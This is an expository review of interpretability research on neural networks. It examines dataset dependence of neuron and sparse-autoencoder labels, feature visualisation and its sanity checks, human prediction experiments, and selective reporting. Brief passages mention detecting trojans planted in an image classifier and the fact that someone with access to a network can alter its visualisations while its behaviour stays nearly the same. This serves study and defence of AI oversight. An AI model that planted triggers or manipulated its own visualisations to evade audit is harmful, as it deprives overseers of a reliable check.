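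Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, examined 924 neurons across all 12 of BERT's layers, treating each component of a layer's output vector as a neuron. For each neuron, they tried every word in BERT's vocabulary and also optimised an artificial input. The best word produced an average activation of 1.3, about 3% of the 42.5 that the artificial input produced. They take this as a warning against interpreting neurons through words. However, the artificial inputs lie in a part of the input space that contains no real words, so the gap between the two activations may have little to do with how BERT processes text.

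Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) come closest to checking this for MLP neurons, in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*. They studied neurons that help to predict one particular token because their output weights closely match it. The neurons came from GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of language models. They ran 10,000 prompts from the Pile, a collection that includes books, code and academic writing, and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most. In all 50 cases they tabulated, the top prompts came from at least two of the Pile's component datasets, and in 36 cases from four or more.

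That is mildly reassuring, but Neo and colleagues did not rank the prompts separately within each component dataset, so they couldn't see whether the pattern changed between them. They also chose neurons they expected to behave consistently. Even these can have several kinds of top example. One neuron that predicts "number" was active before rankings ("peaked at number one") and before identification numbers ("passport number"). A researcher who had only music journalism to study might label it "chart positions", although it would affect the output in the same way in both contexts.

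No one appears to have fully repeated the BERT experiment on a current language model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, still cites the original as its evidence that the choice of dataset can mislead. To depend less on datasets, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split a neuron's weights into components that each favour or suppress a small set of tokens, without running any text through the model. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, descriptions built from these components won two to three times as often in direct comparisons as descriptions based on activations. But the researchers still used top-activating examples from 2 million tokens of the Pile to put the components into words, so the choice of dataset could affect the wording.

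### Two sets of photographs, one image network

In image networks, the choice of dataset also affects the labels that a program assigns. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used the program NetDissect to label the units of a ResNet18 scene classifier, once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images). Both datasets contain photographs in which people have outlined the objects. NetDissect gives each unit the concept whose outlines best overlap the unit's strongest activations, and counts an overlap score above 0.04 as a match.

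For 123 units, both datasets produced a match. Ramaswamy and colleagues' main text says that 60 of these received very different labels, while their appendix says 69, so the share is about half either way. Some examples:

| Unit | Label from ADE20k (score) | Label from Pascal (score) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 386 | autobus (0.067) | bus (0.200) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
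| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | TV (0.086) |

The disagreement over unit 257 is less troubling than the one over unit 446. "Tent" barely passed the threshold for unit 257, so "bus" may simply be the better label, but both of unit 446's scores are well above 0.04.

Some units might get different labels from the two datasets because they are polysemantic, and each dataset reveals a different meaning. Ramaswamy and colleagues reject this explanation because only 7 of the 69 units scored above 0.04 for both of their labels. But the score depends on how common a concept is in the dataset. A unit that activated on every horse would still score poorly for "horse" in a dataset with few horses, because most of its strongest activations there would have to be on other things. So some of the other 62 units may be polysemantic too.

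The two datasets differ in content. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room visible, whereas ADE20k's show the whole room.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probing dataset that resembles the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they keep the network's earlier layers, retrain only the last layer on the probing dataset to reproduce the network's original predictions, and check how often it does. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of the predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal. For a bird classifier, with test photographs from the same collection as its training data, it matched 89.3%. A probing dataset chosen this way is a good guide to what a unit usually responds to, but it may reveal little about unfamiliar inputs. The study covers one scene classifier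 and one pair of datasets, so the share of labels that change could be quite different elsewhere.

### SAE features and the data behind them

The choice of data matters twice for SAE features. The dataset used to train the SAE determines what features there are, and researchers then label those features from examples that may come from a different dataset.

An interim report, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, compares two SAEs for the same layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chatbot model. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on 400 million tokens, but one used text from the Pile and the other used chatbot conversations. Each did best on the kind of text it was trained on. On conversations, the chat SAE accounted for 81% of the variation in the layer's activations and the Pile SAE for 75%. On the Pile, the chat SAE accounted for 74% and the Pile SAE for 81%.

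The features differed more than these figures suggest. The researchers took the average difference between the model's activations after harmful requests and after harmless ones, and tried to reconstruct this direction from each SAE's features. They needed more than 32 features from the Pile SAE to reconstruct it better than a single feature from the chat SAE did. That chat feature activated most strongly at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. One of the most relevant Pile features activated on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. They suggest that harmful requests are so rare in the Pile that an SAE with a limited number of features gains little by using one for them.

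They trained only one SAE on each dataset, so chance may have played a part. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting values and found that two SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared just 30% of their features. Any comparison between datasets needs this baseline. The result for harmful requests probably isn't just luck, because the dataset also seemed to matter in a second pair of SAEs, trained on activations from the model before its chat training. That pair's SAE trained on chat data rebuilt the direction better than the original Pile SAE did, even though the direction came from the chat model.

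Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that recur between training runs account for most of the reconstruction of activations. The other features each contribute little and mostly respond to rare details of wording or spelling. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs trained on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. Reconstruction quality often levels off early, but individual features continue to become more reproducible as the data grows. Training on random samples generally gives more accurate reconstruction, while deliberately varied samples often produce features that are easier to label automatically.

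Researchers can also keep the features fixed and change the test data, which is closer to moving neuron 221 from Quora to Wikipedia. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Gemma 2 that separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and tested them on several datasets. The features transferred inconsistently to datasets of a different kind.

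Such failures are easy to miss if the label leaves out the context in which a feature is active. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines 722 features that an expert had labelled by hand and finds that 101 of them share the label "plural nouns". The expert noted that some of these activate in algebra and others in scientific text. On a dataset of scientific papers, "plural nouns" might predict one of the scientific features very well, but on novels it would predict activations that rarely occur.

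## Do synthesised images show what a unit responds to?

Synthesising an image seems to avoid the problem of choosing a dataset, because the researcher makes the image instead of searching for it. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) compares this to how neuroscientists study a brain cell through its "preferred stimuli", the inputs that make it fire strongly.

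*Feature Visualization* argues that synthesis can also separate what causes an activation from what only appears alongside the cause, such as the spiders that appeared with the webs in one feature's top images. An image built up from noise should contain only what raises the activation. But a different pattern may raise it in photographs.

### How activation maximisation works

To a network, a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. For each of these numbers, one can calculate how quickly a unit's activation would rise if the number increased slightly. The full list of these rates is the gradient. Activation maximisation, the standard method of feature visualisation, uses the gradient as follows:

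1. Start with an image *x* made of random noise.
2. Run it through the network and calculate the gradient of the unit's activation, *f*(*x*).
3. Change every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation: *x* ← *x* + *η* ∂*f*/∂*x*, where *η* sets the size of the step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a chosen number of steps.

As *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out, this finds only a local maximum, meaning that no small change to the image would increase the unit's activation. A very different image might activate the unit more.

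On its own, the procedure produces fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but means nothing to a person. Olah and colleagues don't fully understand why, but they think one cause is that many networks skip positions or pool neighbouring ones, which leaves checkerboard patterns in the gradient. To get a legible image, researchers add a regulariser, a term or procedure that discourages unnatural images. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) gives the general form as maximising *f*(*x*) − *λR*(*x*), where *R* is high for unnatural images and *λ* sets the weight of that penalty.

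Some regularisers penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at each step, which removes noise but also softens real edges. Others shift, rotate or resize the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. A third approach uses a second network, trained on real photographs, to generate the image. This gives the most realistic results, but makes it hard to tell which features came from the unit and which from the generator.

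Many programs also represent the image as a sum of waves instead of a grid of pixels, which makes noise less likely to build up. MACO, a more recent method, fixes the strength of each wave at a value typical of photographs and adjusts only its phase, meaning where its peaks fall.

### Where human judgement comes in

Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 optimisation steps. At each step, the program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. Olah and colleagues judged such settings largely by how good the results looked, and none of these numbers comes from the network that the images are supposed to explain.

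Using a regulariser that favours recognisable images is reasonable for making clear pictures, but it weakens them as evidence. If a unit responds to a texture that has no name, the regulariser may still produce something nameable. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed regularisers can introduce this kind of bias. Generating several different images for the same unit has a similar risk, because requiring them to differ can add unrelated details, such as eyes.

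The starting image matters too. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) adapts the method to image generators. It starts the optimisation from a picture that the generator made while the researchers were artificially strengthening the feature under study, so the picture already shows some of the feature's effect.

Researchers must also decide when to stop the optimisation and which image to print. For one six-image figure in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues stopped three optimisations after 512 steps and the others after 6 or 32, because those versions looked best. They say there is no principled way to choose.

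Even a well-made image may show only what activates the unit most. In *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), entrants tried to identify trojans, hidden triggers planted in an image classifier. Entrants Tagade and Rumbelow found that maximising a class's score tended to bring out its strong, ordinary features and obscure subtler ones such as the trojan, so they had to change what the program maximised. Similarly, the top twenty tokens for the A and B neuron hid its responses to B.

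### A sanity check on Inception-V1

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether a network processes visualisations in the same way as photographs. They studied units in the last layer of Inception-V1, another name for the GoogLeNet classifier in *Feature Visualization*. Each of these units gives the score for one class, so we know what it should respond to. If a visualisation of the "cat" unit explains how the network recognises cats, the visualisation should activate much the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

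They chose ten classes at random, made ten visualisations for each, and took photographs that the network had classified correctly. For every layer, they then calculated the correlation between the activations for two images, using three kinds of pair:

- two photographs of the same class, with an average correlation *s*;
- two photographs of different classes, with an average *d*;
- a photograph and a visualisation of the same class, with an average *v*.

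They reported the score (*v* − *d*) / (*s* − *d*). The score is 1 when a visualisation resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble one another, and 0 when it resembles them no more than photographs of another class do. For example, if *s* were 0.40, *d* 0.20 and *v* 0.21, the score would be 0.05.

The scores were close to 0 through about the first two-thirds of the layers. They rose in the last third, but even a poor visualisation would be expected to score higher there, because the optimisation targets a unit in the final layer. Three different measures of similarity gave the same result. The result comes from a sample of pairs, because comparing every pair of photographs in the full set of 1,000 classes would have taken roughly 1,800 years.

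Low scores in the earliest layers are not a serious problem, since a drawing of a cat also differs from a photograph of one in its edges and colours. Low scores in the middle layers matter more, because Olah and colleagues described some of these layers as responding to parts of objects, and a good visualisation of a cat should resemble real cats at that level.

However, the measure may exaggerate the difference. The largest layer has 802,816 activations (64 channels at each of 112 × 112 positions), so the correlation compares the images position by position. Visualisations often repeat a pattern all over the image. One that activated the right channels in unusual places would get a low score, even though it might satisfy a researcher who treats the whole channel as the unit. Photographs of the same class also differ in layout, which lowers *s*, but they probably differ less from each other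 than visualisations do from photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues also considered whether visualisations fail only because they are unfamiliar. They recalculated *s* and *d* with two other sets of photographs, one containing only objects outside the network's 1,000 classes. Except in the last few layers, same-class photographs in these sets were still more similar to each other than visualisations were to ordinary photographs. They conclude that an ordinary change of dataset cannot explain the failure. But they compared the unfamiliar photographs only with one another. Visualisations of one class might also closely resemble one another, so a fairer test would have compared unfamiliar photographs with familiar ones of the same class.

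The results for last-layer units may not hold for hidden units, which most labels describe. A unit halfway through the network has fewer layers before it, so its visualisation may have fewer ways to activate it by an unusual route. The check is harder to run on hidden units because nobody knows in advance which photographs they should respond to, though a researcher could use the photographs that activate them most. Geirhos and colleagues also acknowledge that other networks might give different results.

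### What the two extremes reveal about a unit

Geirhos and colleagues ask how much a researcher could predict about the unit's activation on any other image if the optimisation worked perfectly and found the images with the highest and lowest possible activations.

In the mathematical version, a unit is a function *f* that turns an input, a list of numbers between 0 and 1, into an activation between 0 and 1. The visualisation provides four facts: the input with the lowest activation, the input with the highest, and the two activations, *f*_min and *f*_max. A decoder is any rule that uses these four facts to predict the unit's activation for every input. Its error is the largest difference between the predicted and actual activation on any input.

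Proposition 1 shows that a decoder that always predicts the midpoint, (*f*_min + *f*_max)/2, is never wrong by more than half the range, (*f*_max − *f*_min)/2. Theorem 1 shows that, without strong knowledge of the unit, no decoder can be guaranteed to do better. For any decoder and any unit, there is another unit with the same four facts for which the decoder's largest error is at least half the range.

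Two units, P and Q, whose input is a single-pixel image show why. The drawing plots each unit's activation (vertical axis) against the pixel's brightness (horizontal axis), with asterisks marking the points they share.

```
1.0 |                        P  P  *
0.9 |               P  P  P
0.8 |                           Q
0.7 |            P
0.6 |                        Q
0.5 |         P           Q
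0.4 |      P
0.3 |                  Q
0.2 |   P
0.1 |         Q  Q  Q
0.0 |*  Q  Q
    +-------------------------------
     0              0.5            1
```

Units P and Q both have their lowest activation, 0, on a black pixel and their highest, 1, on a white one. Their visualisations are therefore identical, and a researcher might label both "white". But on a mid-grey pixel P's activation is 0.9 and Q's is 0.1, so P responds to almost anything that isn't dark, while Q responds strongly only to bright pixels.

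A decoder receives the same four facts for both units, so it must make the same prediction for both. Its prediction for mid-grey will therefore be wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them. Making the shallow part of each line flatter can bring this minimum arbitrarily close to 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues' proof uses completely flat stretches and reaches 0.5, which is no better than the lazy guess.

Theorem 2 is about the easier task of deciding only whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Every decoder still fails for some unit. P and Q lie on opposite sides of 0.5 for every brightness between about 0.28 and 0.72, so any answer for a brightness in that range is wrong for one of them.

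Geirhos and colleagues then asked what a researcher would need to know about the unit beforehand to make reliable predictions possible.

| What the researcher already knows about the unit | Can the activation be predicted, even roughly? | Can one tell which extreme it is closer to? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is part of a neural network | No | No |
| The network was trained to minimise its average error | No | No |
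| Its activation changes no faster than a known rate *L* | No | Only if *L* is small |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It is monotonic (it only rises, or only falls, as the inputs increase) | No | No |
| It is convex (it never rises above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
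| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means there is no guarantee, but the limits are less severe in some of these cases than in others. For convex units, Geirhos and colleagues prove only that the worst error can be a quarter of the range, instead of half. For a weighted sum of two inputs, the four facts often determine the unit completely.

Units that detect different things can still have the same best image. Suppose that one unit's activation is 0.9 × fur − 0.1 × metal + 0.1, and another's is 0.1 × fur − 0.9 × metal + 0.9, where fur and metal each range from 0 to 1. Both activations are 1 for fur without metal and 0 for metal without fur, but for an image with fur and metal they are 0.9 and 0.1. The first unit mainly detects fur and the second mainly detects the absence of metal, yet the best image for each shows fur without metal. Geirhos and colleagues note that a suitable regulariser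 could help. If it limited the overall size of the input instead of each number separately, the best input would be proportional to the weights and would show which feature mattered more.

### Guarantees and typical units

The theorems show that a unit can have a misleading visualisation, but not that such units are common. Geirhos and colleagues respond that their counterexamples are very simple functions that a network could easily learn. They leave open how often training produces such functions, because answering that would require a much better understanding of what networks learn.

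The definition of success also requires a decoder to do well on every possible input, and nearly all possible images look like random noise. A rule that predicted a unit's activation on every real photograph would still fail if it went badly wrong on one image of noise. A researcher who says that a unit detects dogs usually means to describe its behaviour on photographs. People who have seen a unit's visualisations do better than chance at picking which of two photographs strongly activates it, although *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) finds natural examples more helpful for every network tested.

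The theory suggests that units with simpler, straighter responses should be easier to interpret, and Geirhos and colleagues looked for evidence of this in real units. Across 84 units, they compared people's success at interpreting a unit with how sharply the gradient turned during optimisation. Units whose gradient turned less in the first few steps were somewhat easier to interpret (a rank correlation of −0.36). But a second measure, based on how far the whole optimisation strayed from a straight line, had almost no relationship with people's success (0.02). They treat the evidence as preliminary.

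The theory is no reason to replace synthesised images with photographs, because the same argument applies to top-activating examples. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two units can share the five or ten inputs that activate them most and still behave very differently on other inputs. P and Q would be easy to tell apart with a few inputs from the middle of the range.

### Do newer methods pass?

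A simpler requirement is that a network should recognise a visualisation of one of its own classes. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) compares several methods by how often five image classifiers did so. "Fourier" is the method from *Feature Visualization*.

| Network | Fourier | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 21% | 29% | 99.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 60% | 66% | 99.97% |
| DenseNet121 | 16% | 9% | 99.9% |
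| ViT-L-16 | 25% | 44% | 99.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 17% | 25% | 89.6% |

The low figures are surprising, because both older methods are designed to raise the score of the intended class. Apparently the images often raise another class's score even more. Görgün and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, and other settings might have produced higher figures. Still, the results cast doubt on the claim in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations* that MACO's fixed wave strengths keep its images within the range of natural ones.

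VITAL, Görgün and colleagues' own method, uses real images as references instead of maximising the activation. It adjusts the synthesised image until its activations in several earlier layers are distributed similarly to those for the reference images. For hidden units, it gives more weight to activations that contribute to the unit being studied.

Görgün and colleagues' main text doesn't report Geirhos and colleagues' sanity check. VITAL would probably do better on it than the older methods, but only because it optimises images to match the activations of real ones. It also lacks the independence from datasets that made synthesis attractive. For a hidden unit, the references are the patches of training images that activate it most. If those patches all show snow, the visualisation will show snow, even if the unit also responds more weakly to dogs.

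*Feature Accentuation* (2024) includes a version of the sanity check. The method starts from a photograph instead of noise and exaggerates whatever activates the unit, with a penalty for moving too far from the photograph's activations in a chosen layer. Its images pass easily, since on average they resemble photographs of the class more closely than the photographs resemble one another. Ordinary visualisations did poorly on the same test.

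The method partly guarantees this pass too, because the program starts with a natural image and the penalty keeps it close to one. Without the penalty, the results look more like ordinary visualisations. The images can also mislead in a new way. When the researchers accentuated "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, the result contained bus-like features, although "school bus" was one of the classes that the iguana counted against most strongly. They therefore recommend a mask that shows only the parts of the image that contributed to the original activation.

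Other recent methods use image generators. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes Stable Diffusion produce an image that activates the chosen units. This keeps the image realistic, but it limits the result to what a prompt can express. *A Distributional View* argues that relying on a prompt loses information, especially about hidden units, and proposes guiding the generator without one.

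Realistic images are likely to pass the sanity check whether or not they explain anything. For the "cat" unit, an ordinary photograph of a cat would pass even if the researcher had picked it without looking at the unit. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass, in a network whose training images show all cows standing on grass. A realistic picture of a cow in a field will pass the check and still suggest the wrong label. Passing is therefore only weak evidence for a visualisation, though failing is a reason to distrust it.

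### Exploratory and confirmatory use

Geirhos and colleagues accept visualisations as a source of ideas about what a unit might respond to, but advise against using them as evidence that a label is right. They also don't consider the images a reliable way to audit a network that somebody else trained, because someone with access to the network can change its visualisations while its behaviour on natural images stays nearly the same.

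Olah and colleagues made part of this point in 2017, when they wrote that feature visualisation "by itself" would never give a completely satisfactory understanding. They already checked their synthesised images against dataset examples, as with the unit that first seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads and then fur. To confirm the label "fur", a researcher would need photographs chosen without regard to the unit's activation, including some of fur on other animals and some of dogs' eyes with little fur around them. If the eyes activated the unit as strongly as the fur did, "fur" would also be wrong, even if the synthesised images looked like fur.

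## Can people predict a unit's response from the images they are shown?

People who have looked through a unit's top images often feel they know what it detects. One way to check is to show them new photographs and ask which ones activate the unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran what they believe was the first such experiment on hidden units, described in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They used channels of Inception-V1, the classifier that Geirhos and colleagues later used for their sanity check.

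In each trial, one side of the screen shows nine reference images that activate a unit strongly, and the other side shows nine that activate it least. Between them are two new photographs, called query images. Only one activates the unit strongly, and the participant has to pick it. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The participant doesn't have to say what the unit detects, so nobody has to decide whether "fur" and "dog hair" count as the same answer.

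### Photographs against synthesised images

Borowski and colleagues compared reference photographs from ImageNet, the collection on which the network had learned to classify objects, with reference images made using the method from *Feature Visualization*. The first experiment had ten participants, all familiar with this type of network, and covered 45 units. The second had 23 participants, including 13 laypeople, covered 80 units, and also varied the number of reference images.

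| Experiment | Reference images | Correct with synthesised images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nine strongest and nine weakest | 82% | 92% |
| Second | Nine strongest and nine weakest | 72% | 91% |
| Second | One strongest | 65% | 73% |

(For a single synthesised image, the abstract gives 65% and the main text 64%.) Participants who saw no reference images were close to chance, so synthesised images and photographs both clearly help. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a simple baseline, but they helped more than the synthesised images. Participants who answered correctly were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Laypeople did about as well as specialists, and participants did little better on units that researchers had picked for their clear images than on random ones.

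The comparison may seem unfair to synthesised images, because the query images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mostly want to know how units behave on natural images. That is a good reason to prefer photographs for predicting activations on other photographs, but it doesn't show that photographs better isolate what a unit responds to. A participant can match one picture of a bird on a branch with nine others without knowing whether the unit responds to the feathers or the branch.

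The synthesised images also activated the units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimisation when activation reached the photographs' level, but the resulting images had little contrast and showed hardly anything meaningful.

### Choosing between two extremes

Borowski and colleagues made the choice as easy as possible to find the best performance the images could support. They ranked 50,000 photographs by activation. In trials with nine references of each kind, the weak query image was one of the bottom 20 and the strong one was ranked between 91st and 110th, within the top 0.22%.

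A participant with a very incomplete idea of the unit can do very well on such trials. For the A and B neuron, the tokens ranked 91st to 110th would almost certainly all concern A, so someone who had never noticed B would make no mistakes. Trials that offer only a white pixel and a black one would not distinguish the single-pixel units P and Q, which differ only in their responses to the greys in between.

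Participants can also succeed by elimination. Several told Borowski and colleagues that the weakly activating reference images mattered to their decisions, and some said that once they had recognised the weakly activating query image, choosing the other one was trivial. Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised that participants had found the right image.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* includes harder versions of the test for two networks of the ResNet-50 design. The reference images were still the most extreme ones, but the query images came from less extreme parts of the ranking, starting with the 99th percentile. Only 1% of the photographs activate the unit more than an image at that percentile, yet accuracy dropped sharply with natural references and almost to chance with synthesised ones. With natural references, it fell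 further when the query images came from the 95th percentile. The units that people found easiest in the original test were not reliably the easiest in the harder versions.

This test would be unfair if a unit's moderate activations had a different meaning from its strongest ones, because the reference images would then show the wrong thing. The researchers argue that they don't, because the activations have a single peak and tail off smoothly. But a single peak is weak evidence of a single meaning. When plotted together, the non-zero activations of the A and B neuron have one clear peak near 5, and the responses to A form only a flat shoulder between about 7.3 and 8. In any case, a label for the whole unit has to cover its moderate activations, so it is fair to include them in the test. If their meaning is different, the top images are a poor guide to the unit, as the low scores suggest.

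### Covering part of the image

*Feature Visualization* argued that synthesised images isolate what causes an activation. If so, people who have seen these images should be better at predicting how a unit will respond when part of a photograph is hidden. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this with 323 crowdworkers and more than 12,000 trials in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*

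They first repeated the original test online for some of its units. Crowdworkers answered correctly 84% of the time with photographs and 65% with synthesised images, so the advantage of photographs was even larger than in the laboratory. For the new test, they took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and did the following:

1. Cover a square of 90 × 90 pixels, about 16% of the image, with a plain patch.
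2. Try the patch in every possible position and record the unit's activation each time.
3. Keep two versions of the photograph: the one with the lowest activation and the one with the highest.
4. Ask the participant which of the two activates the unit more.

In the example used to explain the task, the reference images suggest that the unit responds to birds, and the photograph shows a bird and a dog. The version with the dog covered should activate the unit more, because the bird is still visible. In most real trials, the answer was less obvious.

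Each of the five conditions had fifty crowdworkers who had passed attention checks. Those who saw no reference images predicted the unit's response correctly 60% of the time. Those who saw synthesised images were correct 68% of the time according to the abstract and 67% according to the main text. Accuracy was 66% or 67% in the other three conditions, which used photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthesised images, and photographs blurred except for the most important region. The margins of error were 3 to 5 percentage points, and only the condition without reference images differed clearly from the rest.

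So seeing the references added about 7 points, and which kind people saw made no measurable difference. Even this gain may overstate what participants learned about the units. Zimmermann and colleagues found that a program that always chose to hide the region with less contrast was right 63% of the time without using any information about the unit. Three of the researchers also scored 63% when they separately applied the rule "keep the main object visible", and 70% when they took a majority vote. The vote isn't directly comparable with individual answers, but it shows how accurate people can be when they consider only which part of a picture is prominent.

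Careless answers probably don't explain the crowdworkers' low scores. The two lead researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher, although they had designed the task and seen the photographs repeatedly.

The task itself may explain part of the result. A square patch of a fixed size can leave much of the relevant feature visible, and the two patches can overlap, so someone who knew the right label might still be unable to tell which version had the higher activation. Consistent with this, accuracy tended to be higher when the two activations were further apart. The 67% score therefore doesn't measure how much people know about causes in general. The comparison between conditions is more informative because everyone faced the same kind of patches, and it doesn't support the claim that synthesised images are especially good at revealing causes.

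### Larger and newer networks

This kind of evidence might work better in larger networks, where having more units makes polysemantic ones less necessary. It might also work better in networks trained on more images, which might rely on features closer to those that people use. *Scale Alone* tested nine image networks with the original forced choice. They ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million adjustable numbers, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two of the nine had been trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

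The researchers chose 84 units at random from each network and collected about 30 answers for each unit. With natural references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. Most of the differences between networks were too small to distinguish from chance. None of the newer networks beat GoogLeNet, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, did slightly worse.

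With synthesised references, scores tended to be lower for networks that classified images more accurately. This could be due to the synthesis method as much as the networks, because researchers had developed its settings mainly for GoogLeNet. The study adjusted the most important settings for each unit. It left vision transformers out of this part because there was no generally accepted way to synthesise images for them. With synthesised images, a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input scored much higher than the ordinary version, but photographs were still more helpful for it.

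### An automated version of the test

Testing every unit this way would cost about $25,000 even for GoogLeNet, which is a small network. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a program. The program uses DreamSim, a network that its developers adjusted to agree with human judgements of how similar two pictures look.

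For each query image *q*, the program calculates *H*(*q*), its average similarity to the strongly activating references, and *L*(*q*), its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. It then compares the two query images:

*D* = [*H*(strong) − *L*(strong)] − [*H*(weak) − *L*(weak)]

Suppose the strong query image has similarities of 0.6 and 0.3, and the weak one 0.4 and 0.5. Then *D* = 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4. A positive value means the program favours the right image. The formula 1/(1 + *e*^(−*αD*)) turns *D* into a probability of answering correctly, which is 0.5 when *D* is 0. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel set the constant *α* using human answers for 5% of the units that people had already tested. A unit's Machine Interpretability Score is its average probability over 20 trials.

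The scores correlated at 0.80 with people's results for individual units. Because each unit had only about 30 human answers, even a perfect measure would have reached only about 0.82. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel then used the program to predict people's results on untested units. In GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and gave them to 236 new participants. People did better on the high-scoring units than on randomly chosen ones, and worse on the low-scoring units, with a correlation of 0.85. These predictions are much stronger evidence for the measure than its fit to the existing data.

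They could then score more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. The earlier study tested only nine networks, too few to show this with photographs.

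A high score doesn't necessarily mean that a unit has learned something worth knowing. Zimmermann and colleagues followed a ResNet-50 through training and found that its average score was above chance before training began. The untrained network's units seemed to depend heavily on colour, and people can match images by colour without knowing anything about objects. The score jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined as the network became more accurate. The researchers suggest that the network first learned simple colours and shapes, and later replaced them with features that are harder to recognise.

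The program only measures which pictures look alike. It has no label for the unit and no explanation of what activates it, yet it predicts which units people will find easy almost as well as the human data allow. People may still think about what the unit detects during the test, but they don't need to do so to pass.

### Does a correct prediction show understanding?

Asking people to predict a unit's response has advantages over asking them whether an explanation makes sense. A prediction is either right or wrong, whereas Borowski and colleagues found that participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the same synthesised images were. Predictions can also be compared with those of people who have seen no explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as the probability of a correct prediction with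 it minus the probability without it. By this measure, natural references improved accuracy by roughly 40 percentage points when participants chose between extreme photographs, but by only about 7 when they judged the effect of a patch. A unit therefore has no single score for how well people understand it, because the score depends on what they have to predict.

Scores also depend on the explanation, so a low score could mean that the unit has no simple meaning or that the reference images convey it poorly. A high score doesn't show that the unit is a better choice than some other direction in its layer. *Scale Alone* takes above-chance performance as a sign that studying single units is "not entirely misguided", but acknowledges that it doesn't rule out other ways of encoding features. None of these experiments gave people the same task with random directions, which in the BERT study produced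 patterns as often as neurons did. In a first automated comparison, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found no systematic difference between the original units of an image network and the features of two kinds of SAE.

The forced choice would test a label better if the query images distinguished it from the most plausible alternatives, as contrastive examples can. People who mistook the spider-web feature for a spider detector would still choose correctly between a spider on its web and a car, but they would choose wrongly between an empty web and a spider away from its web.

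## Could selection or chance produce the same evidence?

Borowski and colleagues drew most of their units at random, but researchers who present interpretable neurons usually don't. They look at many neurons and report a few, choose which top examples to show, and write the label after seeing those examples. Each choice can make the evidence look stronger than it is, even if everything they report is true.

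### Choosing what to print

The choice of neurons matters most when clear ones are rare. For example, OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 scored well on only about 1,000 neurons. A paper's ten examples could all come from that group and be labeled correctly, but they would give no evidence about the other 306,000 neurons.

Choosing which examples to show can hide the ones that don't fit the claim. If 12 of a neuron's top 20 photographs show dogs, four photographs drawn at random from the 20 will all show dogs only about 10% of the time (12/20 × 11/19 × 10/18 × 9/17), but an author who picks the four clearest examples can show four dogs every time.

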